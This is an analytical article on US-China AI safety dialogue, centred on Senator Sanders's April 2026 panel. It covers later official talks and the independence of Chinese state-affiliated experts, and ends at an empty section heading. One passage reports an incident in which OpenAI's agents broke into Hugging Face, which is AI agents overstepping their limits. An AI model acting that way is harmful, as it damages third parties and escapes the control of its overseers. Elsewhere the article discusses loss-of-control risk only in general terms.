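# AI safety dialogue between American and Chinese researchers, and the independence of state-affiliated experts

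## The 2026 Capitol Hill panel, the kinds of dialogue and the meaning of disinterested advice

Researchers from the United States and China have met for some years to discuss the risks that people will misuse advanced artificial intelligence (AI), that armies will let it make decisions it should not make, or that its developers will lose control of it. Many of the Chinese participants are state-affiliated experts, meaning researchers who hold a government advisory post or work at an institution that a government funds or directs. Most of the meetings are private and attract little notice. A public one in Washington in April 2026 started an argument about whether such experts can give American lawmakers disinterested advice on regulation, meaning advice not shaped by what the adviser, or the adviser's employer or government, stands to gain.

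### The panel

On the evening of April 29, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont hosted a discussion at the Capitol on the danger AI poses to human survival. The North American speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Two researchers joined by video from China: Xue Lan, who teaches science and technology policy at Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The event was livestreamed and ran for about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Sanders said in a notice from his office, *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, that he was holding the discussion because the people who build AI admit they may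 not be able to control it.

Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, published a full transcript in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Sanders began by asking whether Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, exaggerates when he puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. None of the four thought so. Tegmark put the risk well above 20 percent if development continues without regulation, and Krueger put it above 50 percent if nobody acts. Zeng gave no number, but argued that nobody has scientific evidence that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all mental tasks) can be kept safe, or a practical method for doing so. He also worried about current AI systems, which in his view process information without understanding it, though their users believe they do understand.

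Sanders then asked how AI could escape human control. Krueger answered that companies are building agents that act on their own for long periods, and that researchers do not know how to reliably give these agents the goals their makers intend. Zeng pointed instead to human choices, saying that people lose control when they hand decisions to a machine, or when the machine works too fast for them to notice that they should step in.

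The questions to Xue were about governments. He called international efforts on AI "fragmented" and gave three causes: uncertainty about the risks, technology that changes faster than rules do, and rivalry between the leading countries. Asked what China does at home, he said general principles came first, then laws on data and cybersecurity, then rules for particular products such as generative AI. He said regulators avoid heavy punishment unless the public is in clear danger, and that the system "still has weaknesses and problems here and there." He rejected the "inaccurate narrative" of an AI race between the two countries and proposed joint work on safety standards and technical protocols, as well as help for countries without advanced AI.

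The other two speakers, Tegmark and Krueger, made almost all the proposals for American law. Tegmark wanted AI companies to meet safety standards before they sell a product, as drug and car makers must. Krueger wanted development to slow down and, given the odds as he sees them, to stop. Neither Chinese guest proposed a bill or a rule for the United States. Zeng did say that he, Xue and Tegmark all supported a statement calling for a halt to superintelligence. Such a halt would affect American companies most because they lead the field.

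Washington treats AI as a contest with Beijing, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and others objected to the inclusion of researchers from China. Xue chairs a Chinese national expert committee on AI governance, and Zeng is a member. Sanders replied that if President Donald Trump could sit down with President Xi Jinping, leading scientists from the two countries could do the same (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026).

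### Track 1, Track 1.5 and Track 2

Diplomats sort international talks by who takes part in them. Track 1 dialogues are official talks between governments, such as the meeting on AI that American and Chinese officials held in Geneva in May 2024. Track 1.5 dialogues are unofficial, but some officials take part, usually in a private capacity. In the Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue, for example, which a University of California institute founded in 1993, scholars meet with foreign-ministry and defense officials from the United States, China, Japan, Russia and the Koreas. Track 2 dialogues bring together non-officials, such as academics and former officials, who often report back to their governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since 2019.

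The term "track two" dates from a 1981 article by Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, and the psychiatrist William Davidson. Their reasoning still explains why governments tolerate such meetings and sometimes encourage them. Officials speak for a state, so anything they say may count as a concession, and most keep to their instructions. A professor can suggest an idea that the government at home is free to disown, but nothing the professor says binds anyone.

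Ties to government are part of what makes a Track 2 meeting useful. An American who wants to know what the Chinese government might accept learns little from a Chinese scholar it never consults. But the Sanders panel does not fit the scheme well. It was public, its host was a single legislator with no power to negotiate, and its audience was American voters and lawmakers. Xue and Zeng appeared there more as advisers than as go-betweens, so their government connections are a reason to scrutinize them more closely.

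### Official talks since 2024

When the panel met, the two governments had held only a few Track 1 talks on AI. They have since held more in quick succession.

- May 14, 2024, Geneva. Officials held the first intergovernmental dialogue devoted to AI, which Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed on the previous November. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.
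- November 16, 2024, Lima. Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put the point in their written accounts of the meeting. They attached no means of verification, by which one side could check that the other keeps to it.
- May 2026, Beijing. Trump met Xi about two weeks after the Sanders panel. In the run-up, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House and the Chinese government were considering AI for the agenda, as Pekingnology noted. A dedicated AI dialogue followed only in September.
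- September 20, 2026, New York. Bessent, who had criticized the panel in April, proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the talks left out export controls, the US restrictions on selling advanced chips and related technology to China.
- September 25–26, 2026, Washington. At the end of Xi's state visit the governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents.
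- November 19, 2026, Shenzhen. Trump and Xi discussed AI alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports a briefing in which China's Commerce Ministry described the September exchange as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, but diplomats and security officials ran those talks. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade negotiations, run the current ones.

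The two governments call the September agreement by different names. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," while the Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so here it does not mean AI that far exceeds humans. The White House also claimed that the two sides had agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). But Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, kept to "artificial intelligence" in *Urgent* (2026), its English bulletin on the agreement.

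The two texts closely match in substance. Both provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another round in or by November, and an incident channel. The details they leave open matter more than the name. Berkowitz pointed out that neither side had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. Two months later the channel still did not work, and senior officials contacted each other directly instead, according to Reuters reporting summarized in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the September summit as having produced no major breakthrough, though analysts in the article saw value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

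In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. He added that both should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Six days later, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad.

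The only evidence for the military part of the Shenzhen understanding is Bessent's account. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. Trump spoke more loosely of "joint guardrails" at a press conference (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times).

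The Chinese record is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it. The official readout promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, noted that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It also compared the understanding with the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. The Lima statement is much narrower than Bessent's version, but it exists in writing. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained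 which operations count as major, how much human involvement is enough, or how anyone would monitor compliance. It is reasonable to conclude that the presidents talked about human control of AI, but so far only the American side has claimed that China accepted a commitment about conventional military operations.

Planning for the next round continued after Shenzhen, and 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News group, gave the date as November 27. In a Caixin commentary of November 24, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri still looked ahead to the round and argued that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Whether the delegations met on November 27 is unconfirmed. Trump and Xi have another opportunity to talk at the Miami summit of the Group of 20 (G20) major economies, which Inquisitr's *Trump says Putin can attend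 G20 summit but doubts he will* dated to December 14 and 15. In early December Trump said that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026).

### Three meanings of "disinterested"

Bessent had a stake in the success of the Shenzhen trip, and nobody outside the room can check his account of it. Sanders's audience had a similar difficulty judging his guests. Zeng himself offered a standard for judging them when he told the panel that the world needs scientists who speak the truth "from the perspective of science, not from the perspective of benefit," and who keep "a very independent role." He added that all four speakers came from science or science policy, as though that met the standard. Much of the dispute over the panel treats the three different properties in his standard as one.

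Having no stake in the outcome is the most demanding of them. Xue's advice to stop talking of a race between the two countries shows the problem. If Washington no longer saw a race, it would have less reason to keep its export controls, which Beijing wants gone. Krueger, like the Chinese guests, had something to gain. He told the audience that he had founded a nonprofit, Evitable, whose name is a reply to the claim that nobody can stop the development of AI, and he wants that cause to succeed. A stake does not prove that the advice is slanted. A person may recommend a policy that happens to benefit his country because he thinks it correct, but a listener usually cannot tell whether he would recommend it anyway.

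Independence is freedom from instruction and from punishment for what one says. It does not always accompany disinterest. A tenured professor who owns shares in an AI company is independent but has an obvious interest, while a junior official may gain nothing from a particular rule and still have orders to defend it. Xue's and Zeng's job titles do not show how independent they are, because that depends on what their posts require and on what happens to people in such posts who contradict the government.

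Being right is a third quality, and neither of the other two guarantees it. At the panel Zeng argued that AI with mathematically proven, complete safety may be impossible, citing Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, who proved limits on what formal systems and computers can establish. His argument goes further than their results support. The results rule out a general method that settles such questions for every possible program, but engineers do prove properties of particular programs designed for the purpose. Whether anyone can do so for advanced AI is an open question. A reader can find this weakness without knowing who employs Zeng, and his employer did not cause it. Xue's description of international AI governance as fragmented would likewise be accurate from any speaker.

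The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the best-known account of disinterestedness in science in a 1942 essay now known as "The Normative Structure of Science." He listed it as one of four norms, alongside universalism (judging claims by impersonal criteria), common ownership of results, and organized skepticism. Merton warned against confusing disinterestedness with altruism. Scientists, like other people, want fame, money, priority over rivals and victory for their country. He argued that science differs in how its institutions control those motives. Scientists publish their results, colleagues test them, and a rival can make a career by exposing an error, so cheating is a poor strategy whatever the scientist's character.

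On Merton's account, then, it is useful to ask who can check an adviser's claim and what happens to the adviser if it proves false. The answers can differ between claims made in a single appearance. Zeng cited a benchmark from his institute that sorts threats from AI into 94 classes. Other researchers can examine it and publish arguments that a class is empty or missing. Xue's judgment that Chinese rules have supported AI development "in a balanced way" is much harder to test, and the people best placed to dispute it work in China, where doing so may have consequences for them.

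Merton also saw that scientists' control over one another weakens when they address laypeople who cannot judge the work, because they then have more room to exploit their authority. Every speaker on the Capitol livestream was in that position. No colleague can test Krueger's estimate of a more than 50 percent risk by rerunning an experiment, and most of the audience could not assess his reasons for it.

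Merton's norm of universalism forbids rejecting a claim because of the nationality of the person who makes it. He was writing during the Second World War, with the Nazi rejection of "Jewish" physics in view. The norm protects the Chinese guests' claims only where others can test them. Advice on regulation combines such claims with judgments about which risks are worth running and whose losses count, and a Chinese adviser and an American senator may disagree about those judgments without either being mistaken.

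## The case for listening to Chinese experts who hold state posts

Supporters of talking to experts like Xue and Zeng see the experts' advisory posts as a reason to do so, even if the experts are not disinterested. They reason that some risks from advanced AI cross borders, so if only one country adopts safety rules, the other's systems still endanger both. The governments can agree on common rules only if they understand the dangers in roughly the same way. In China, the people best placed to bring that understanding into government are experts whom officials already consult.

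### The shared danger

At the Sanders panel, Xue said that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe," according to Pekingnology's transcript. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University, has made the argument at greater length. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026), published shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, lists cyber operations, biological research, autonomous military systems and disinformation as areas where trouble in one country can quickly spread. Xiao wrote that AI might give small groups, or even individuals, biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. She also feared that a government could mistake another country's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

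Some Americans with security backgrounds also favor talking with Chinese experts about AI risk. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes an April trip to Shanghai and Beijing to discuss loss of control, the risk that AI systems become too autonomous and capable for people to oversee and correct. Steven Kelly is a retired FBI agent who served on the National Security Council staff, Mark Beall was the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's AI center, and Karson Elmgren is a researcher on China. They argued that neither country can manage such risks alone, that making common cause on them "is not a concession," and that if Americans stay away, others will build the frameworks without them. A consensus document from a US-Chinese dialogue, published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2025), likewise recognized systemic AI risks that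 no single country can address.

The argument covers fewer risks than its supporters sometimes suggest. In September, Xiao (2026) proposed in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the official dialogue also take up child protection and employment, where she thought the two governments could most easily show goodwill. Both countries have these problems, but each can pass its own laws on them. Zeng told the panel that ten Chinese ministries had recently issued rules on humanlike chatbots, which cover their use by children. Tegmark said it made no sense to leave American children unprotected because of China.

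Xiao's article also cited the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. By her account, an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the attack, which she took as evidence that countries need to cooperate when AI fails. The example is weaker than it looks, because anyone can download an open-source model and the defenders did not need the Chinese government's help.

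Krueger told the panel that when he calls for slower development, people most often reply that China would keep going. Opponents of American regulation use that reply as a reason to do nothing, while supporters of dialogue use it as a reason to seek an agreement. The reply is stronger now that Chinese models have come closer to American ones. Xiao described the shock in Silicon Valley at Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone can download and run. An American safety law would not bind Moonshot, but it would still reduce the danger from American companies' systems, which are among the most capable in the world. The need for Chinese cooperation is therefore no reason to postpone American rules.

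Tegmark argued that the two governments could cooperate without trusting each other. In his view, whoever builds superintelligence first will be the first to lose control of it. No government wants to be overthrown, so each has a reason not to build it and to stop others from building it. This works only if both governments believe they would lose control, because a government that expects to keep control still has a reason to build it first.

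### Why the post matters

Supporters of dialogue therefore put great weight on how well officials in both capitals understand the technology. Even basic terms still need clarifying. When CISS and the Brookings Institution held the fourteenth round of their dialogue in Munich in February 2026, the more than 40 participants spent part of it clarifying what "loss of control" means, according to CISS (2026). The September agreement also left open what counts as an incident.

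In *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister and the founding chair of CISS, draws on a book by Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. She explains that the three thought absolute trust between nations impossible, but expected talks at several levels to give China and the United States a common strategic vocabulary and a better understanding of each other's red lines.

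Someone then has to explain all this to the people in power, a difficulty that Xiao called an "expertise-authority gap" and saw in both countries. Companies, universities and specialized safety groups have much of the knowledge about the most advanced AI, while governments have the authority to make policy and manage crises.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. It finds that academics in China are often the main conduits for policy ideas and frequently advise senior leaders. It describes Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and also profiles Zeng, Fu and Andrew Yao. Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and Xi has publicly praised his scientific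 work in a letter.

An American who refused to meet anyone with state ties would have few people left to meet. Singer and colleagues noted that university presidents in China are generally Communist Party officials and that universities keep their research in line with national objectives. A professor without an advisory post still works within that system but is less likely to be heard by senior leaders.

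### What American and Chinese supporters want

The speakers from North America wanted dialogue to lead to limits on AI. Sanders compared the task to Cold War nuclear treaties and complained that the Senate had not seriously discussed the danger. Krueger thought the main obstacle was a lack of will. He did not believe that Washington had ever told Beijing that AI could kill everyone and asked Beijing what it would take to stop. Tegmark wanted both countries to give up superintelligence and work on narrower systems that people can control, for example to cure diseases.

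Other Americans have a more modest aim. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports former US officials saying that talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Talks can provide this insight even if the Chinese experts have no influence at home, as long as they know something useful and reveal it.

Fu has long made the Chinese case for cooperation. In 2019 she told Kissinger that people could keep AI under control if the United States and China worked together, but that machines were more likely to "gain the upper hand" if the two countries used AI against each other. By the end of 2020 she was calling for them to build a global system of AI governance together, as The Star's *China-US relations* (2020) reported. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) described technology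 advancing steeply while relations between the two countries decline. She counted geopolitical interference as a safety concern alongside the dangers of present and future AI, and blamed American efforts to block China's technological progress.

A reader can accept that the danger is shared without accepting that Washington must lift its restrictions. The two governments reached their September agreement while American export controls were still in force. Xiao asked for less than Fu, urging both sides not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. Yet Trump and Xi still discussed AI in Shenzhen three days after the November chip rules. Nobody outside the talks knows whether China would have offered more without those rules.

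The Chinese supporters also want a larger role for the United Nations and for poorer countries. Xue asked the two powers to help other countries build AI capacity, because he found it "frightening" to imagine a world in which a few countries and companies held the most powerful tools. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report that proposed managing the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) through a framework centered on the UN. They released it at a conference that China's main AI regulator organizes, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organization Concordia AI. Fu pointed to a Chinese-led UN resolution on capacity building, which the General Assembly adopted in July 2024 with support from more than 140 countries.

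These aims can conflict with a halt. New infrastructure and technical help would spread AI, though they could also help poorer countries test systems for safety. The aims also match Chinese diplomacy. In September a foreign ministry spokesman called for the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the two countries should keep AI under human control and discuss global rules, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

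The Chinese experts were less united on stopping superintelligence. Zeng supports a halt but told the panel that he was not against powerful AI as such. He disagreed with Krueger's bleak forecast and thought a scientific breakthrough could produce a "super altruistic" AI that cares about weaker beings. Xiao considered a sweeping cooperation framework unrealistic and preferred to work on narrow areas where interests overlap, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Americans who hope these experts will press Beijing for a permanent ban may therefore be disappointed, even if officials listen to them closely.

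### Whether access brings influence

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that experts with access to officials also influence them. An official can consult a professor and ignore the advice. Evidence of influence would include an idea that experts expressed before the leadership did, and a route by which it could have reached the leadership, such as a drafting committee. The evidence would be stronger if the government then acted on the idea to its own disadvantage, for example by delaying the release of a Chinese model that failed a safety test. Agreement between experts and officials proves little by itself, because advisers also repeat what their government already thinks.

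The experts probably took their view of the UN's role from the government. Singer and colleagues described the UN as the Chinese government's traditional choice for international talks, so Zeng's report supported an established position. It is harder to tell where the idea of human control came from. In 2021 an advisory committee chaired by Xue called for AI to remain always under human control, and Xi used almost the same words at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. But according to Fu, the State Council had already called for safe and controlled AI in its 2017 development plan, so the committee may have refined an official idea rather than introduced it.

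The case for listening to these experts is stronger on catastrophic risk. Zeng and other Chinese academics signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A year later Yao and Xue co-wrote an article in *Science* with other researchers that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. A launch document called for early warning thresholds for systems that could threaten humanity. Two months later the party's Politburo held a study session on AI, and its official summary called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi went further in July 2026, when he urged constantly improving measures "to forestall loss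 of control," as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

That order of events fits the access argument. Singer and colleagues took the Politburo session as a sign that the group might be influencing China's leaders. Elmgren, one of the three, later joined Kelly and Beall's trip to China, so he has a professional stake in such contacts. The leaders may also have had their own reasons for concern. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a highly capable model in January 2025, and a dangerous system built in China would trouble them more than a foreign one that most Chinese people cannot use.

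Experts have at least one visible route to influencing policy. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs an official group whose vice-chairs come from state bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At its first meeting, on March 31, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance," according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. On April 4, a national standards committee listed the safety of AI agents among its priorities for 2026. His remarks came too late to explain the list, but his position gives him a regular chance to influence such work.

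The experts can point to some success in getting companies to make safety commitments, all of them voluntary. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI developers from several countries promised to set risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures. A Chinese industry alliance guided by a government ministry then drew up its own commitments, and seventeen companies signed them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Xue told the Sanders panel that he and others had organized the signing of an updated version in 2025.

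Binding rules have changed much less. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, China's revised Cybersecurity Law gained a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, and guidelines for AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly. When Singer and colleagues studied CnAISDA in 2025, it did not appear to have its own staff or budget, or any role in testing Chinese models. Its website was apparently only in English. Its Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of its English name. Singer and colleagues thought the government backed it largely to gain a place in international discussions. They described its members' concern about catastrophic risk as a minority position in Chinese AI policy, and thought it was too early to say whether the association would change policy at home.

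Official attention has grown since then. In September 2026 China's AI regulator warned of loss of control and of AI's biological risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. One would expect this if the experts had influence, but a regulator can issue a warning much more easily than a rule that Chinese companies must obey.

### Messengers and decision-makers

Critics can object that Americans mistake messengers for decision-makers, but supporters reply that they know the difference. Concordia AI said that Chinese experts' views are not official policy but help shape the debate within China. Kelly and colleagues described their trip as a chance to test ideas and build relationships in preparation for serious dialogue. Xiao wrote that the main obstacles were political, and she proposed that agencies on both sides name contacts for AI emergencies, which leaves the decisions with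 officials.

A messenger can be useful if officials have workable ideas when they are ready to act. After the two governments announced in May that they would resume official talks, researchers at CISS wrote a report that drew on all fourteen rounds of their dialogue with Brookings. The report gave Chinese negotiators ideas to work from, although its publication does not show that they used them.

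This defense suits private meetings better than the Sanders panel, where Xue and Zeng spoke mostly to congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

Xue also seems to have prepared his answers. His institute at Tsinghua, I-AIIG, later posted a transcript, *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), that closely follows what he said but words some of Sanders's questions differently. For example, it includes a question that calls geopolitical rivalry "the big elephant in the room," a phrase that does not appear in Pekingnology's transcript. Prepared answers are normal at public events, and they show what a well-connected Chinese expert is willing to say on the record, but they reveal much less about what he tells the State Council.

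## The case against taking advice on regulation from Chinese state-affiliated experts

Most of the prominent critics of the Sanders panel objected before it met. Treasury Secretary Bessent posted his criticism on April 27, two days before the event, according to Newsquawk's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent criticises Senator Sanders over AI regulations* (2026). He accused Sanders of asking foreigners to tell Americans how to regulate AI, and said the real danger was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard," as quoted in Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026). Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, posted his objections the same day. Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute in Washington, also objected before the panel met, in comments to Fox News. Andreessen called the Chinese involvement "concerning,"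 according to Stoll's Daily Wire article *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*. The Washington Post's editorial board published "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous" the day after the event.

Some of the coverage got the guests' names wrong. Chinese family names come first, so Xue Lan is Professor Xue and Zeng Yi is Professor Zeng. Fox News called them "Lan" and "Yi," and Stoll also used "Yi" as a surname. Both men sometimes put their given names first in English, which may explain the mistake. Several critics also called the two "officials." They are academics, but they do substantial advisory work for the government. Zeng told TIME that he was "highly involved in policymaking through national governance committees," a remark Fox News attributed to "Li."

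Critics make four logically independent arguments: that an expert who answers to the Chinese state cannot say things that would harm it, that China gains from American regulation, that inviting these experts lends China legitimacy, and that the state decides which experts may speak.

### What a state adviser cannot say

*Bernie's Beijing Panel and the Horseshoe AI Doomers*, an article in the American newsletter The Dossier, makes the case most bluntly. It denies that Xue and Zeng are "independent academics offering disinterested wisdom" and calls them state-aligned figures.

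The argument holds even if neither man lies. An adviser can believe everything he says and still leave out whatever would embarrass his government. If a Chinese ministry had concealed a dangerous AI failure, or Beijing planned to ignore an agreement it was about to sign, a senator who asked a Chinese government adviser about AI policy would be unlikely to hear of it. He would hear about laws and voluntary commitments, which is what Xue described to Sanders. Such omissions are harder to correct than false statements because the listener does not know that anything is missing.

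Harrigan cited the case of Manus AI, a startup whose founders had already moved to Singapore, as evidence of the state's power over people who work in AI. Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the company and had stopped the founders from leaving China during the review. A government that does this to entrepreneurs could also pressure a professor. But the Manus case was about who owns a company, and the critics gave no evidence about what advisory posts stop people from saying.

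Even if the posts restrict what their holders can say, this matters more for some questions than for others. Beijing loses nothing when Zeng explains that people can lose control of AI by handing it decisions too quickly, so there is little reason to suspect that he held back. Xue's account of Chinese regulation deserves more suspicion. He admitted to weaknesses without naming any, and neither Tegmark nor Krueger specializes in Chinese law, so they could not have supplied the missing details. Sanders could have fixed this by adding a foreign scholar of Chinese regulation to the panel.

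### Who gains from American rules

The Dossier argued that an American slowdown would benefit only China, which is not slowing down. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defense technology company Palantir, said China was "desperate to use the left" to set America back, according to Stoll. The Post's editorial board accused Sanders of trying to obstruct American AI development and thereby serving Beijing's interests, according to a critical response from Hong Kong, *人工智能安全亟待列入中美峰會議程* (China Review News Agency, 2026).

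This argument is strongest on enforcement. The Dossier argued that a global prohibition on AI advances could bind America but not China. If an American company broke such a rule, employees, journalists, competitors or the courts might expose it. Outsiders would find it much harder to learn whether a Chinese laboratory had done the same. Some supporters of a slowdown share this worry. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called in September for slowing down in some respects, but told CBS News that the "toughest aspect" was what to do if China did not honor a slowdown, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026).

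Much of the anger at the panel was about a bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March, which would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes a broader set of rules. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called the idea "idiocy" and warned that it would give China an edge, according to Fox News. Michael Rosen of the American Enterprise Institute went further, writing in the Washington Examiner that Beijing appeared to be orchestrating a campaign against American data centers through Sanders.

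The dates do not support Rosen. According to Stoll, Sanders proposed a moratorium in December, more than four months before the panel, and Rosen gave no evidence of Chinese involvement then. In Townhall's *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington* (2026), Joe Grogan, a former domestic policy adviser to Trump, cited a finding that 12 groups opposed to data centers had received more than $39 million from foreign donors, but he did not say that any of the donors were Chinese.

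The guests' statements also fit the argument poorly. Neither proposed a rule for the United States, and Xue praised a style of regulation in which officials work with companies and avoid heavy punishment. That would be an odd way to persuade Americans to adopt burdensome laws. Zeng's support for halting superintelligence fits better, since American companies would have the most to give up. But Tegmark and Krueger, who don't answer to the Chinese government, want at least as much.

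China's interests are also more mixed than the critics allow. Beijing gains if American companies fall behind, but it loses if an American system causes a pandemic or a cyberattack that reaches China. A Chinese adviser therefore has a selfish reason to recommend rules that prevent such accidents, which would also benefit Americans. Suspicion makes more sense when an adviser recommends something that would reduce American capability without making anyone safer.

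Some Americans reject the premise that the United States cannot risk regulating AI at home because China will not. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called that assumption misguided. Whether a rule makes the United States lose its lead depends on what the rule requires. A testing requirement that takes two weeks is a much smaller burden than a ban on new data centers.

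### Legitimacy and the global standard

Bessent's remark about the global standard raises a different worry, which would apply even if everything the guests said were true. Grogan wrote that their presence served to "legitimize China's AI playbook." Fox News reported that both men had championed approaches that would give China a larger role in writing global rules. According to Pekingnology, the Post's editorial board noted that they had argued for involving the United Nations. Harrigan complained that Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table" when Americans decide how to handle AI.

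The critics did not explain in detail how one evening's discussion would help China write global rules. Most plausibly, it would do so by influencing other countries. If a US senator treats Chinese advisers as authorities on AI safety, Chinese diplomats can mention this to governments that have not yet chosen whose standards to follow.

A week after the event, Xue's institute, Tsinghua University's I-AIIG, publicized it in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). The article described a "joint warning" by leading scholars of the two countries. This overstated the event, at which four people answered a senator's questions in turn. Universities everywhere advertise their professors' appearances, but the article does show that appearing on Capitol Hill had some value to the institute.

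Sanders's reply that Trump himself meets Xi, which Semafor reported on the day of the panel, works best against this argument. Trump's visit to Beijing and Xi's to Washington each gave China far more standing than a video link to an evening event. A critic who cares mainly about legitimacy ought to object to the summits as well. The critic could answer that a president gets something in return, such as trade concessions, while Sanders got nothing.

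Some opponents of a slowdown also think the most powerful countries tend to set safety standards and international rules, as the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* argues. If so, whether China writes the global rules depends on whether its technology leads America's, and a panel in Washington with two professors on a screen would make little difference.

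American policy can also strengthen China's image. Fortune (2026) reported in August that a group of senators had warned that sudden and opaque restrictions on access to American models create "an opening for the PRC." Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said that foreign customers would protect themselves by adopting Chinese or other foreign systems. According to the Lawfare article, the Commerce Department's ban on Fable 5, an Anthropic model, had damaged the trust of users around the world by the time the department reversed it. The panel probably did little for China's reputation compared with episodes like this.

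### Who chooses the speakers

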